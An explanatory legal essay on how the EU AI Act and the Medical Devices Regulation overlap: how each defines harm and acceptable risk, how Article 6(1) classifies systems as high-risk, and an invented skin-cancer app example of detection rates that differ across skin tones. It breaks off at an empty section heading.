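# When horizontal AI rules and sectoral safety law disagree about what counts as harm

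## Why can two safety laws apply to the same AI system?

In the European Union, product safety law and AI law can both apply to the same system because they cover it for different reasons. A program that marks suspected tumours on lung scans for a radiologist falls under the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) because its maker sells it for diagnosis, and under the AI Act because it infers its output from the data it receives. The MDR is a sectoral law, since it governs one kind of product, while the AI Act is a horizontal law, since it governs AI systems in every sector. The maker has to comply with both unless an explicit rule sets one aside.

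Two safety laws could apply to the same product before AI was regulated. For example, a device for testing blood or tissue samples can also be a machine. Under the European Union's 2017 law on such devices, its maker must then also meet the requirements of machinery law where a machinery hazard exists and those requirements are more specific. With AI, the European Parliament and the Council had a further reason for a second layer of law. In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, they list risks they regard as inherent to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. They say the AI Act complements product law by addressing these risks "without duplicating" it. This is better read as a goal, because a few recitals later they concede that the AI Act and machinery law might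 overlap, and a good part of the amendment exists to reduce duplicated work.

### How EU product safety law works

Most EU product safety laws follow the New Legislative Framework. Under it, the law contains only essential requirements, which specify a result (for example, that a device must not endanger patients) but not how to achieve it. The technical detail is in harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, draft at the European Commission's request. Manufacturers do not have to use these standards. But once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Article 8 of the MDR applies this rule to medical devices.

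The annexes of the MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), roughly follow the order of a manufacturer's work. Annex I contains the general safety and performance requirements. Annexes II and III cover technical documentation, including documentation on surveillance after sale. Annex IV covers the EU declaration of conformity, and Annex V covers the CE marking.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements. The amount of outside scrutiny varies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe eight main procedures, or modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, meant for simple, low-risk products, manufacturers assess their own products. Under module B, a notified body, which is an independent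 organisation designated by a member state, examines the design, and a second module covers production. Under some of the other modules, a notified body assesses design and production together.

If the assessment succeeds, the manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, and the product can circulate throughout the EU. National authorities mainly check products already on the market, which EU law calls market surveillance, and they can have unsafe ones withdrawn.

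### How the AI Act is built

Parliament and Council borrowed most of this apparatus for the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination and privacy. The MDR focuses on the quality and safety of devices, so the two laws start from different ideas of harm. In the 2024 text of the Act, available as AGORA's *EU AI Act*, most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, who uses the system professionally.

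The Act contains four main groups of rules. The first prohibits certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The second group covers high-risk systems, which providers may sell only if the systems meet a set of requirements. The third imposes transparency duties on certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. For instance, providers of generative AI must mark synthetic images, audio and text. The fourth, in a separate chapter, covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers of these models must document them and give technical information to the companies that build on them. These duties fall under two annexes, which EU-OSHA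 (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists in its summary of the Act.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk category. Under the product route, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law also requires a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of an AI system that times the closing of lift doors. The system is a safety component even if its maker only wants the lift to run efficiently, because a malfunction could injure someone. A system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

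The use route covers systems intended for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing loan applicants. A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Some systems qualify by both routes. If the product concerned is a medical device, the provider then follows the MDR's conformity assessment procedure.

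Seven articles contain the substance of the high-risk regime. In the text as amended in July 2026, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, they require the following:

- Article 9: The provider must run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, covering foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.
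- Article 10: The provider must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must examine them for harmful bias.
- Article 11: Before sale the provider must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and must then keep it up to date.
- Article 12: The system must log events automatically, so that people can later trace how it functioned.
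- Article 13: The provider must design the system, and write its instructions, so that deployers can interpret the output and know the system's limits.
- Article 14: People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which includes disregarding its output and stopping it.
- Article 15: The system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its life.

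Whether these articles bind a product maker directly depends on which section of Annex I lists the product's own law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows the current list. Section A contains laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. The seven articles apply directly to these products, alongside the sectoral law. Section B contains other product laws, including those on cars, aviation, rail and, since July 2026, machinery.

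The Commission's draft guidelines, for example, treat lane assistance in a car as a safety component because a sudden wrong turn of the wheel could cause a collision. If the system also meets the second condition, it is a high-risk AI system. But for Section B products such as cars, Article 2(2) of the AI Act applies only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing, and final articles that mostly amend the sectoral laws. Articles 9 to 15 therefore do not directly bind the car maker. Corresponding duties apply only when EU institutions write them into the vehicle rules.

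### One medical device from design to sale

The lung-scan program belongs to Section A, so its maker must comply with both laws in full once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The first legally important step is to write down the program's intended purpose, such as marking suspected tumours on lung scans for a radiologist to review. Under the MDR, that text makes the program a medical device and largely determines its risk class. Under the AI Act, the program is then itself a regulated product, and it is high-risk if its MDR class requires assessment by a notified body.

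The maker has duties under both laws during development. The MDR requires it to show that the device is safe and performs as intended, and one of the European Union's stated aims for that law is reliable data from clinical investigations. The AI Act requires the maker to examine whether the scans used to train the model represent the patients on whom hospitals will use it, and whether biases in those scans could lead to worse results for some groups. The maker also has to build in logging and a way for the radiologist to overrule the program.

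The maker can largely combine the paperwork for the two laws. Article 11(2) of the AI Act calls for a single set of technical documentation covering both, and Article 9(10) allows the maker to include the AI Act's risk management in the procedure it already runs for the device.

There is also only one conformity assessment. Under Article 43(3), as amended in 2026, the maker follows the MDR procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements and the maker's quality management system as part of it. A body designated only under the MDR may do this if its designation included a check of certain AI Act criteria for notified bodies, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether enough bodies will apply in time, and the maker cannot sell the device without the assessment.

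After the assessment, the maker signs the declaration of conformity and affixes one CE marking, which stands for compliance with both laws. Article 7 of the MDR limits what the maker may then claim about the program. The maker cannot advertise it for breast scans if the assessed intended purpose covered only lungs. A hospital that uses the program becomes a deployer under the AI Act and monitors how it operates, partly through its logs. The maker must keep collecting evidence from use under both laws.

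### Application dates and the state of the standards

As of December 2026, most of this double regime does not yet apply. The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, apart from the recent additions, and its chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. But a notified body examining the lung-scan program today does so under the MDR alone, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption matters a good deal for products with long lives. If the maker of the lung-scan program sells a first unit before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model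 afterwards without meeting Articles 9 to 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

The main official reason for the delay was missing standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, which came out in July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development that month. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency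 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also pressed the Commission over the transparency of the bodies that draft the standards.

EN 18286 covers quality management, the provider's internal procedures under Article 17. It does not cover any of the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which are the core of the high-risk regime, so providers cannot yet rely on a presumption of conformity for those requirements. The lack of standards also affects products for which sectoral law lets a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards, as EU toy law does in some cases. Article 43(3) allows this for a product with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act requirements. If neither exists by August 2028, those manufacturers will need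 a notified body.

Parliament and Council have also told the Commission to request standards that would help manufacturers satisfy both the AI Act and a product law. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers of those models to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Four relations between overlapping laws

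"Overlap" or "conflict" between the AI Act and product law can mean at least four problems that call for different remedies, though people in industry and government often speak of them as one.

Duplication occurs when both laws require the same thing, so that one piece of work could satisfy both. For example, they might each require a risk management file with the same contents. Merging the procedures avoids the wasted effort.

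Two laws differ in strictness when both regulate the same point and one demands more. A maker can always comply with both by following the stricter rule. For example, if one law required it to keep certain records for five years and the other for ten, keeping them for ten years would satisfy both.

Two laws contradict each other when one requires an act that the other forbids. If one law obliged a hospital to delete a patient's data after a year and another obliged it to keep the same data for ten, the hospital could not comply with both, no matter how much money it spent or how careful it was. A legislator or a court would have to decide which duty prevails.

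A gap is a harm that neither law requires anyone to prevent, although each may appear to leave it to the other. Gaps are easy to miss in consultations about regulatory burden because companies have little reason to complain about harms that other people suffer. Gaps can also be temporary. When Parliament and the Council moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to ensure that replacement AI requirements in machinery law apply by 2 August 2028, expressly "to avoid a legal gap".

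## How does each law define harm?

Neither the AI Act nor the MDR defines harm, but both define risk. *Article 3* of the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm occurring and the severity of that harm. Article 2(23) of the MDR, the earlier law, uses almost the same wording. Because this formula does not specify which bad outcomes count as harm, a manufacturer can apply the same method under both laws and get different results.

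### The outcomes each law covers

The table compares the two laws with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, and with two other bodies of law that can apply to AI systems.

| Law or standard | What it protects | A harm that an AI system could cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Health, safety and fundamental rights | A recruitment program ranks women below equally qualified men |
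| MDR | Health and safety of patients, users and other people | A scan program misses a tumour |
| ISO 14971 | People's health, property and the environment | Faulty software makes a pump deliver an overdose |
| Machinery Regulation | People and, where relevant, domestic animals, property and the environment | A robot fails to stop for a worker |
| Prudential banking law | The lender's ability to absorb losses | A credit model underestimates how many borrowers will default |

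The AI Act aims to protect more than it requires providers to assess. In the text that ETO AGORA hosts, Article 1 counts democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among the Charter rights that the Act protects. But under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the risk management duty, a provider can leave out risks that it could not reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if a clinic bought a triage program and let only its private patients use it, that might raise a question of equal treatment, but the program's provider could do little about it.

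Product law has traditionally dealt with injury and damage, so the AI Act is unusual in also covering fundamental rights. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, which treats AI systems as products that harmonised rules can make safe. A provider has to handle discrimination or a loss of privacy much as a toy maker handles a choking hazard, by estimating how likely and how serious it is and then reducing it. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, whereas the MDR's covers only death, serious deterioration of health and serious threats to public health.

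The general requirements in Annex I of the MDR concern the clinical condition and safety of patients and the health and safety of users and others. The MDR protects some rights elsewhere, for instance by requiring informed consent for clinical investigations. But Annex I does not require manufacturers to treat discrimination or loss of privacy as risks of the device. Even its rules on unauthorised access are meant to keep the device working as intended, not to keep patients' data confidential.

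The MDR does not define harm, so manufacturers tend to use the definition in ISO 14971. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, that definition covers people's injuries and ill health, as well as damage to property or the environment. However, Agarwal (2021), writing in a trade journal, found that manufacturers often misunderstand and misapply the standard's basic terms, including harm.

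ISO 14971 broadened its definition of harm in 2019. According to Matrix Requirements' *What are the 3 main changes in the new ISO 14971 version?*, the new edition removed the word "physical" before "injury", and an annex explains that data breaches and failures of system security can also harm people. A manufacturer should therefore consider the distress of a patient whose diagnosis leaks. It is much less clear that the standard covers cases where a device treats one patient worse than others without affecting health, property or the environment.

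The Johner Institute also points out that harm usually comes as a chain, in which each link meets the standard's definition. For example, a program misses a melanoma, treatment starts late, the cancer spreads and the patient dies. The manufacturer has to decide which link to assess, and that choice affects both the probability and the severity. If the program misses melanomas mostly in one ethnic group, the unequal treatment may itself be a harm to fundamental rights under the AI Act, whether or not the later links follow, while under ISO 14971 only its consequences count as harm.

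Device law takes a narrower view of harm for a historical reason. Ebers (2024), in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act*, explains that the EU regulates the physical hazards of medical products before sale, while the member states regulate medical practice, including patients' autonomy, dignity and trust. This division worked as long as a doctor stood between the product and the patient, but it works less well when a chatbot or care robot deals with the patient directly, because rules on professional conduct cannot ensure that a program behaves well. Ebers adds that standards are still lacking for dangers to mental health and patients' rights from such contact.

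EU guidance partly fills this gap for medical devices that are also high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the device laws and the AI Act fit together. According to RAPS's *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI*, manufacturers should keep assessing known and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights as part of risk management. The law firm King & Spalding reads the guidance as also requiring them to verify, during validation, that the device does not infringe the rights of the people concerned. But these duties come from the AI Act, so they will not bind makers of new devices before August 2028. Until then, the risk file of a typical device can lawfully leave out discrimination that does not affect anyone's health, although data protection and equality law still apply.

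In banking, prudential law and the AI Act define harm very differently. Prudential law requires a bank to measure its risks and hold enough capital to survive losses. If a credit model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group, the bank forgoes some interest, but its solvency is not in danger because it cannot lose money on loans it never made. Under the AI Act, which lists the assessment of loan applicants as a sensitive use, this is a central example of harm. A model that approves too many unreliable borrowers threatens the bank but may treat every group alike, so a supervisor who checks a model for one of these problems learns little about the other.

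### When is a risk acceptable?

No law in the table requires zero risk, so each needs some way to decide how much is tolerable. In medicine, that decision depends largely on the benefit to patients. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) notes that regulators call a device safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, while patients often take "safe" to mean that it will not hurt them.

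The MDR states this test several times. Point 1 of Annex I accepts risks that are reasonable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, provided they are compatible with a high level of protection. Under point 2, the duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" does not require measures that would worsen the ratio of benefit to risk. Point 8 requires the manufacturer to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and side effects, and to show that what remains is acceptable given the evaluated benefits. Article 2(53) defines a clinical benefit as a positive effect on an individual's health that can be expressed in a meaningful and measurable outcome, or a positive effect on patient management or public health.

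A Montreal AI Ethics Institute research summary reports that the Commission once required a change to the ISO standard so that device makers would reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The survey of industry responses found that this left companies unsure when to stop reducing risks. It also seemed to encourage them to hide their cost-benefit analysis without necessarily giving it up.

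Article 9(5) of the AI Act resembles point 4 of the MDR's Annex I. Both require that someone judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the product overall, and both put safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training. However, Article 9 does not mention any benefit that could be weighed against the risk. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the article does not specify what to compare that risk against.

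The MDR itself has a rule of this kind for certain products without a medical purpose, such as cosmetic contact lenses. These have no clinical benefit to weigh against their risks, so point 9 of Annex I allows them either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. Perhaps the AI Act uses a similarly neutral formula because high-risk systems range from tumour detection to the sorting of job applications, and a clinical measure of benefit would make no sense for most of them.

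Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 9 of the AI Act allows a system's benefits to be weighed against its risks. Ebers argues that it does not, although the MDR does. His example is a neural network that diagnoses more accurately than a transparent program but whose workings nobody can fully explain. Under the MDR, the manufacturer can defend the opacity as an acceptable risk by showing that better diagnosis outweighs it. It is uncertain whether the same argument would succeed under the AI Act.

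Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act more flexibly, using the safety-regulation principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A provider would have to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits, and society would tolerate the remaining risk because the system is useful. One argument for this reading is that Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's purposes.

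Teichmann's reading seems the more workable of the two, at least for medicine. It is hard to say whether missing 5% of cancers is acceptable without knowing how many cancers doctors would miss without the program. But the MDR gives the provider a right to rely on benefits and the text does not, so a notified body could reasonably refuse an argument that rested on usefulness alone. The manufacturer of an AI medical device must satisfy both laws, and meeting the MDR's benefit-risk test does not establish compliance with Article 9.

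Ebers is less convincing when he contrasts the MDR's duty to reduce risks as far as possible with the "appropriate balance" in Article 9(4) of the AI Act. That balance concerns how a provider combines the measures for the Act's various requirements. Article 9(5) sets a strict standard for the risks themselves, requiring providers to reduce them as far as technically feasible.

### An invented example: the skin-cancer app

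Chakraborty and Setty write that unrepresentative training data can, for example, lead to under-detection of skin cancer on darker skin, resulting in delayed treatment or unnecessary interventions. Ebers makes the more general point that a device trained on one dataset may predict disease accurately for some groups but not for others. The following app and all its figures are invented.

The app examines photographs of moles and tells users whether to see a doctor. Its maker sells it for adults of every skin tone. Both laws will apply because a notified body has to assess the app. One percent of users in each skin-tone group have skin cancer.

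| | Lighter-skinned users | Darker-skinned users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Cancers | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Cancers detected | 95 | 7 | 102 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 70% | 92.7% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 30% | 7.3% |

The maker decided before testing that the app must detect at least 90% of cancers. The app passes because 100 of the 110 cancers are among lighter-skinned users, whose results largely determine the overall detection rate. It could miss six of the ten cancers among darker-skinned users and still detect 99 of the 110, which is exactly 90%.

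A maker that counts only medical harm can still see the difference if it calculates the risk for each group. The chance of having a cancer that the app misses is 5 in 10,000 for a lighter-skinned user and 30 in 10,000 for a darker-skinned user. If a missed cancer is equally severe in both groups, the risk as both laws define it is six times as high for darker-skinned users.

Several rules in device law could stop the maker from relying on the average. Under point 15.1 of Annex I, a diagnostic device must be sufficiently accurate for its intended purpose, and the manufacturer must state the limits of its accuracy. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* adds that clinical evidence under the MDR must come from data representative of the intended patients and the setting where they will use the device. Since the maker sells the app for all skin tones,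 a notified body should ask how well it performs on dark skin. It could then find that a 30% miss rate is too high for this part of the intended population.

The maker may not find out how well the app detects cancer in darker skin, though, because the MDR does not expressly require a separate threshold for each skin tone. A test sample with the same mix of skin tones as the app's users is representative in one sense, but it contains only ten cancers in darker skin. If the app detects seven of those ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to show whether it works well or badly for this group. To estimate a rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points either way, the maker would need about 80 such cancers. It would have to recruit roughly 8,000 darker-skinned users to find that many at the app's cancer rate, or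 deliberately collect more images of confirmed cancers from this group.

Under the AI Act, the maker has to consider unequal detection as a risk in itself, because Article 21 of the Charter names colour as a forbidden ground of discrimination. The law firm Hogan Lovells, describing the EU guidance, says manufacturers of AI medical devices must detect, prevent and mitigate biases that could compromise health and safety, infringe fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups.

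Article 9(8) allows the maker to choose its own metrics and thresholds, as long as it sets them in advance and they are appropriate to the intended purpose. The 90% average meets the first condition but arguably fails the second, because the intended purpose covers people for whom the app detects only 70% of cancers. The assessment also depends on how the maker describes the hazard. If the risk file lists only "missed cancer", the average may look acceptable. If it lists missed cancer in darker skin separately, both Article 9(5) and point 4 of the MDR's Annex I require an acceptable result for that hazard, regardless of how good the results are elsewhere.

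So for this app, the laws differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. A careful notified body could object to the 70% figure under device law alone, because the unequal treatment leads to missed cancers. The laws differ more on the remedy. The maker could narrow the intended purpose to lighter skin and add a warning, which might solve its problem under the MDR. The thousand darker-skinned users would then have no app. It is unclear under Article 9 whether excluding them would remove the risk to non-discrimination or make it worse.

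The laws differ more clearly when nobody's health suffers. Suppose instead that the app detects 95% of cancers in both groups but rejects one in five photographs of dark skin as unreadable. The people affected have to take time off work to see a doctor, who finds every cancer in time. This would probably not be harm under ISO 14971, since there is no injury or damage to property. Under the MDR, the rejections might be a shortcoming in performance. Under the AI Act, the maker should examine whether the app puts people at a disadvantage because of their skin colour.

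### Can a benefit to most patients offset a rights violation suffered by a few?

A 70% detection rate can be a gain or a loss for darker-skinned users, depending on how many cancers doctors would have found without the app. Suppose doctors would have found half in each group. The app then raises detections from 50 to 95 among lighter-skinned users and from five to seven among darker-skinned users. Both groups gain, though lighter-skinned users gain much more. Now suppose doctors would have found 80% in each group, and that users whom the app reassures do not see a doctor. Detections rise from 80 to 95 among lighter-skinned users but fall from eight to seven among darker-skinned users. Total detections still rise by 14, but the smaller group is worse off than it would be without the app.

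The case for offsetting is strongest when both groups gain. A ban would then achieve equality by taking 45 additional detections from one group and two from the other, which would help no patient. Rights law does not always require such a ban. Article 52 of the Charter permits limits on many rights if they are necessary and proportionate, and EU equality law allows some practices that indirectly disadvantage a group if they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The MDR includes public health in its definition of clinical benefit, which gives a manufacturer some basis for counting gains across the whole population.

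One argument against offsetting is that medicine normally weighs risks and benefits for the same person. A patient accepts a drug's side effects because the drug may cure that patient. In the second scenario, darker-skinned users bear the added risk while other people receive the benefit. The MDR's wording gives this argument some support, since point 1 of Annex I refers to benefits to "the patient", and a favourable total does not show that every group of patients benefits. The MDR is stricter about research. Article 62 requires the rights, safety, dignity and well-being of participants in a clinical investigation to prevail over all other interests, so a manufacturer cannot justify violating a participant's rights by pointing to the many patients the results might help.

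A second argument against offsetting is that the benefit often does not depend on the violation. The app would find just as many cancers in lighter skin if its maker collected more images of darker skin and retrained the model. Where that is technically feasible, Article 9(5)(a) of the AI Act requires the maker to reduce the risk through design, and the 95 detections do not justify leaving the detection rate for darker skin at 70%. A proportionality test leads to the same result, because a disadvantage that the maker could avoid is not necessary.

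These arguments leave a fairly narrow area of disagreement. Few people would defend a disparity the maker could easily remove, and not many would ban an app that helps every group merely because it helps them unequally. The hard case is the second scenario after the maker has done everything feasible. A regulator who added up detections would approve the app, while one who protected each group separately would refuse it or restrict it to the group that benefits. Protecting each group separately fits better with fundamental rights, which exist partly to protect people from being sacrificed for a larger total. But neither the MDR nor the AI Act states this as a rule, and no court has decided the question under Article 9.

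### Can rights harms be measured as probability times severity?

Under the AI Act's definition of risk, a harm to rights must have a probability and a severity. Critics object that a right is either respected or violated. On this view, a case of discrimination cannot be minor in the way a burn can, and a provider that ranks violations by severity has already treated some of them as tolerable. Another objection is that risk assessment works with averages, while rights belong to individuals, so a system with a low average risk can still violate a particular person's rights.

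There is also no agreed unit of harm. A manufacturer can count missed cancers but can't quantify lost dignity or privacy. Teichmann acknowledges that the AI Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable bias or intrusion into privacy, although it puts risks to rights on a par with safety risks. Developers must make some of the value judgements themselves, and he expects standardisation bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time. He adds that the Charter and its case law can guide what is reasonable, but that balancing AI's benefits against risks to rights takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

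Part of the objection depends on reading the definition too literally. Both laws define risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, and neither requires multiplying them. Product safety assessors often place severity in ordered categories such as "minor" or "critical", because there is no natural way to say how many lost fingers equal one death. Courts also grade interferences with rights. For example, when judges decide whether surveillance is proportionate, they consider how much data the authorities collect and how intimate it is.

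The probability of a rights harm is often measurable too. The skin-cancer app's miss rates of 5% and 30%, for example, are ordinary test results. They do not prove unlawful discrimination, which also depends on the cause and on any justification, but without them nobody would know to investigate. A maker that left rights out of its risk file because it could not quantify them would in practice give them no weight.

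The maker has a good deal of discretion over measurement. From the same results, it could truthfully report that most of the missed cancers (five of eight) occurred in lighter-skinned users, that detection rates differed by 25 percentage points, or that the miss rate was six times as high for darker-skinned users. If the maker chooses the metric after seeing the results, it can choose the one that makes the app look fair. Article 9(8) limits this by requiring metrics to be defined in advance, but it does not specify which ones.

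This discretion is a larger problem than the lack of a unit, because the AI Act gives it first to the company that wants to sell the product. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical chapter on the law, argues that many key provisions delegate regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective means of redress. The criticism is somewhat weaker for medical devices, since a notified body examines the manufacturer's judgement before sale. But notified bodies with decades of experience in clinical safety may have little in discrimination or privacy.

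The objection holds against a single score that adds rights and health together, because a maker could then offset discrimination with a better average detection rate. But a maker could still report detection and false-alarm rates for each group, explain in words which rights are at stake and why it considers the remaining differences justified, and set a minimum rate that every group must meet, whatever the average. For the skin-cancer app, a minimum detection rate of 90% in each group would have exposed the problem, provided the test included enough cancers in darker skin.

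## Can a system be high-risk under one law and low-risk under the other?

Yes, and it can happen in both directions. The MDR sorts devices into class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). A diagnostic program in class IIa needs a notified body's assessment, which makes it a high-risk AI system under the AI Act even though device law puts it in the second-lowest class. Hogan Lovells reports that, according to EU guidance, high-risk status under the AI Act does not raise the device's MDR class.

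The opposite can happen when a hospital builds a diagnostic program for its own patients. The program may inform life-and-death decisions, but no notified body assesses it, and according to Mondaq, such in-house devices do not automatically count as high-risk AI systems.

The high-risk label matters for more than physical safety, because Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which include duties to look for bias and reduce risks to fundamental rights, apply only to high-risk systems. For regulated products, Article 6(1) relies on sectoral law to determine who has these duties.

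### Three steps under Article 6(1)

A provider can work through Article 6(1) by answering three questions:

1. Does one of the laws in Annex I cover the product? The annex lists laws and not individual products, so the answer depends on the scope of, for example, toy law or lift law.
2. Is the AI system itself the product, or a safety component of the product?
3. Does the sectoral law require a third-party conformity assessment for the product?

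If any answer is no, Article 6(1) does not apply. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk regardless of how it is delivered, including as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

The third question is complicated because some sectoral laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Under the draft guidelines, AI in such products is still high-risk. On this reading, a toy maker's choice of how to prove compliance does not change the risk category of the AI in the toy. The same position appears in a recital of the 2025 Toys Safety Regulation.

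None of the three questions concerns fundamental rights. The draft guidelines call the mechanism "safety-based". They quote the official guide to EU product rules, which says that legislators deciding on outside assessment should consider the product's risk to public interests such as health, safety and the environment, the complexity of its design, and whether manufacturers produce it in large series or to order. Legislators who applied these criteria to lifts or pressure vessels decades ago were not thinking about discrimination, but their decisions now determine whether the maker of an AI system for such a product has to check for discrimination.

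### Medical software under Rule 11

When medical software is sold on its own, the AI system is the device, which settles the second question. The outcome then depends only on the MDR class, which Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR assigns according to what the software is for and how badly a wrong decision could hurt the patient.

| Purpose of the software | MDR class | High-risk under Article 6(1) if it uses AI? |
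|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment that could cause death or irreversible damage to health | III | Yes |
| Informs such decisions where they could cause serious deterioration of health or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Informs other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb | Yes |
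| Monitors other bodily processes | IIa | Yes |
| Has any other medical purpose | I | Usually no |

The last row includes the word "usually" because class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments need a notified body for those aspects. The row also covers little medical software, since most of it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment and therefore belongs in class IIa or above.

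One official example of class I software is an app that turns selected symbols into speech, for instance for people with cerebral palsy. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11 (Class I), 2025-6 (AI Act), Free Q&A*, a newsletter for makers of medical software, criticizes the example for having little to do with real products and says one of the more than 50 health apps published in recent years would have been more useful.

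The maker of such an app might add a language model that expands the symbols into full sentences. The model could write fluently for most users but misrepresent those who speak a minority dialect, which would affect their dignity and freedom of expression. The app would still have no diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, so it would presumably stay in class I. Its maker would assess it without outside review, and the AI Act's Articles 9 to 15 would not apply. The MDR's general safety requirements would apply, but they do not cover these harms.

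An infusion pump might have an AI component that detects blockages in the tube from changes in the motor's current. A pump that delivers medicines is in class IIa or higher, so it needs assessment by a notified body, and software that controls the pump shares its class. The AI component is a safety component because it is meant to protect the patient. All the high-risk requirements therefore apply, including the duty to examine the training data for bias. The rules on accuracy and robustness make sense here because a missed blockage could be dangerous, but examining motor current data for bias will probably reveal very little.

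### How Annex III brings some systems back in

A program that decides which patients an emergency department sees first can be high-risk even if it is not a medical device. Point 5(d) of Annex III lists emergency triage, along with the sorting of emergency calls and the dispatch of first responders. The European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III include a system that ranks patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis. They apply the same rule to triage software that is a medical device but falls outside Article 6(1), such as one in class I. Point 5(d) classifies these systems directly by their use, and the guidelines' reasons for this include discrimination as well as danger to life.

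Other uses besides emergency triage work this way. The law firm Taylor Wessing points to mental health apps that read facial expressions through a camera, because Annex III covers emotion recognition. Annex III also lists health insurance pricing and decisions on eligibility for essential public services.

A triage program can remain high-risk under Annex III even with a human reviewer. According to the draft guidelines, a tool that flags life-threatening calls is high-risk even if the call-taker makes every decision. A system that a provider splits into several modules also remains high-risk if the modules together influence the decision.

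However, the list covers only part of healthcare. The draft guidelines leave out systems that schedule medical appointments, transcribe emergency calls or estimate healing times so that a hospital can manage its beds. A scheduling program that gives some groups of patients later appointments could affect equal treatment and, in serious cases, the patients' health. But the program does not deal with life-threatening emergencies, so point 5(d) does not apply.

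Annex III is also a closed list. The Commission can add uses within its eight areas, which include employment, education and essential services, but medicine as such is not one of them. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law to add it.

### What changed in July 2026

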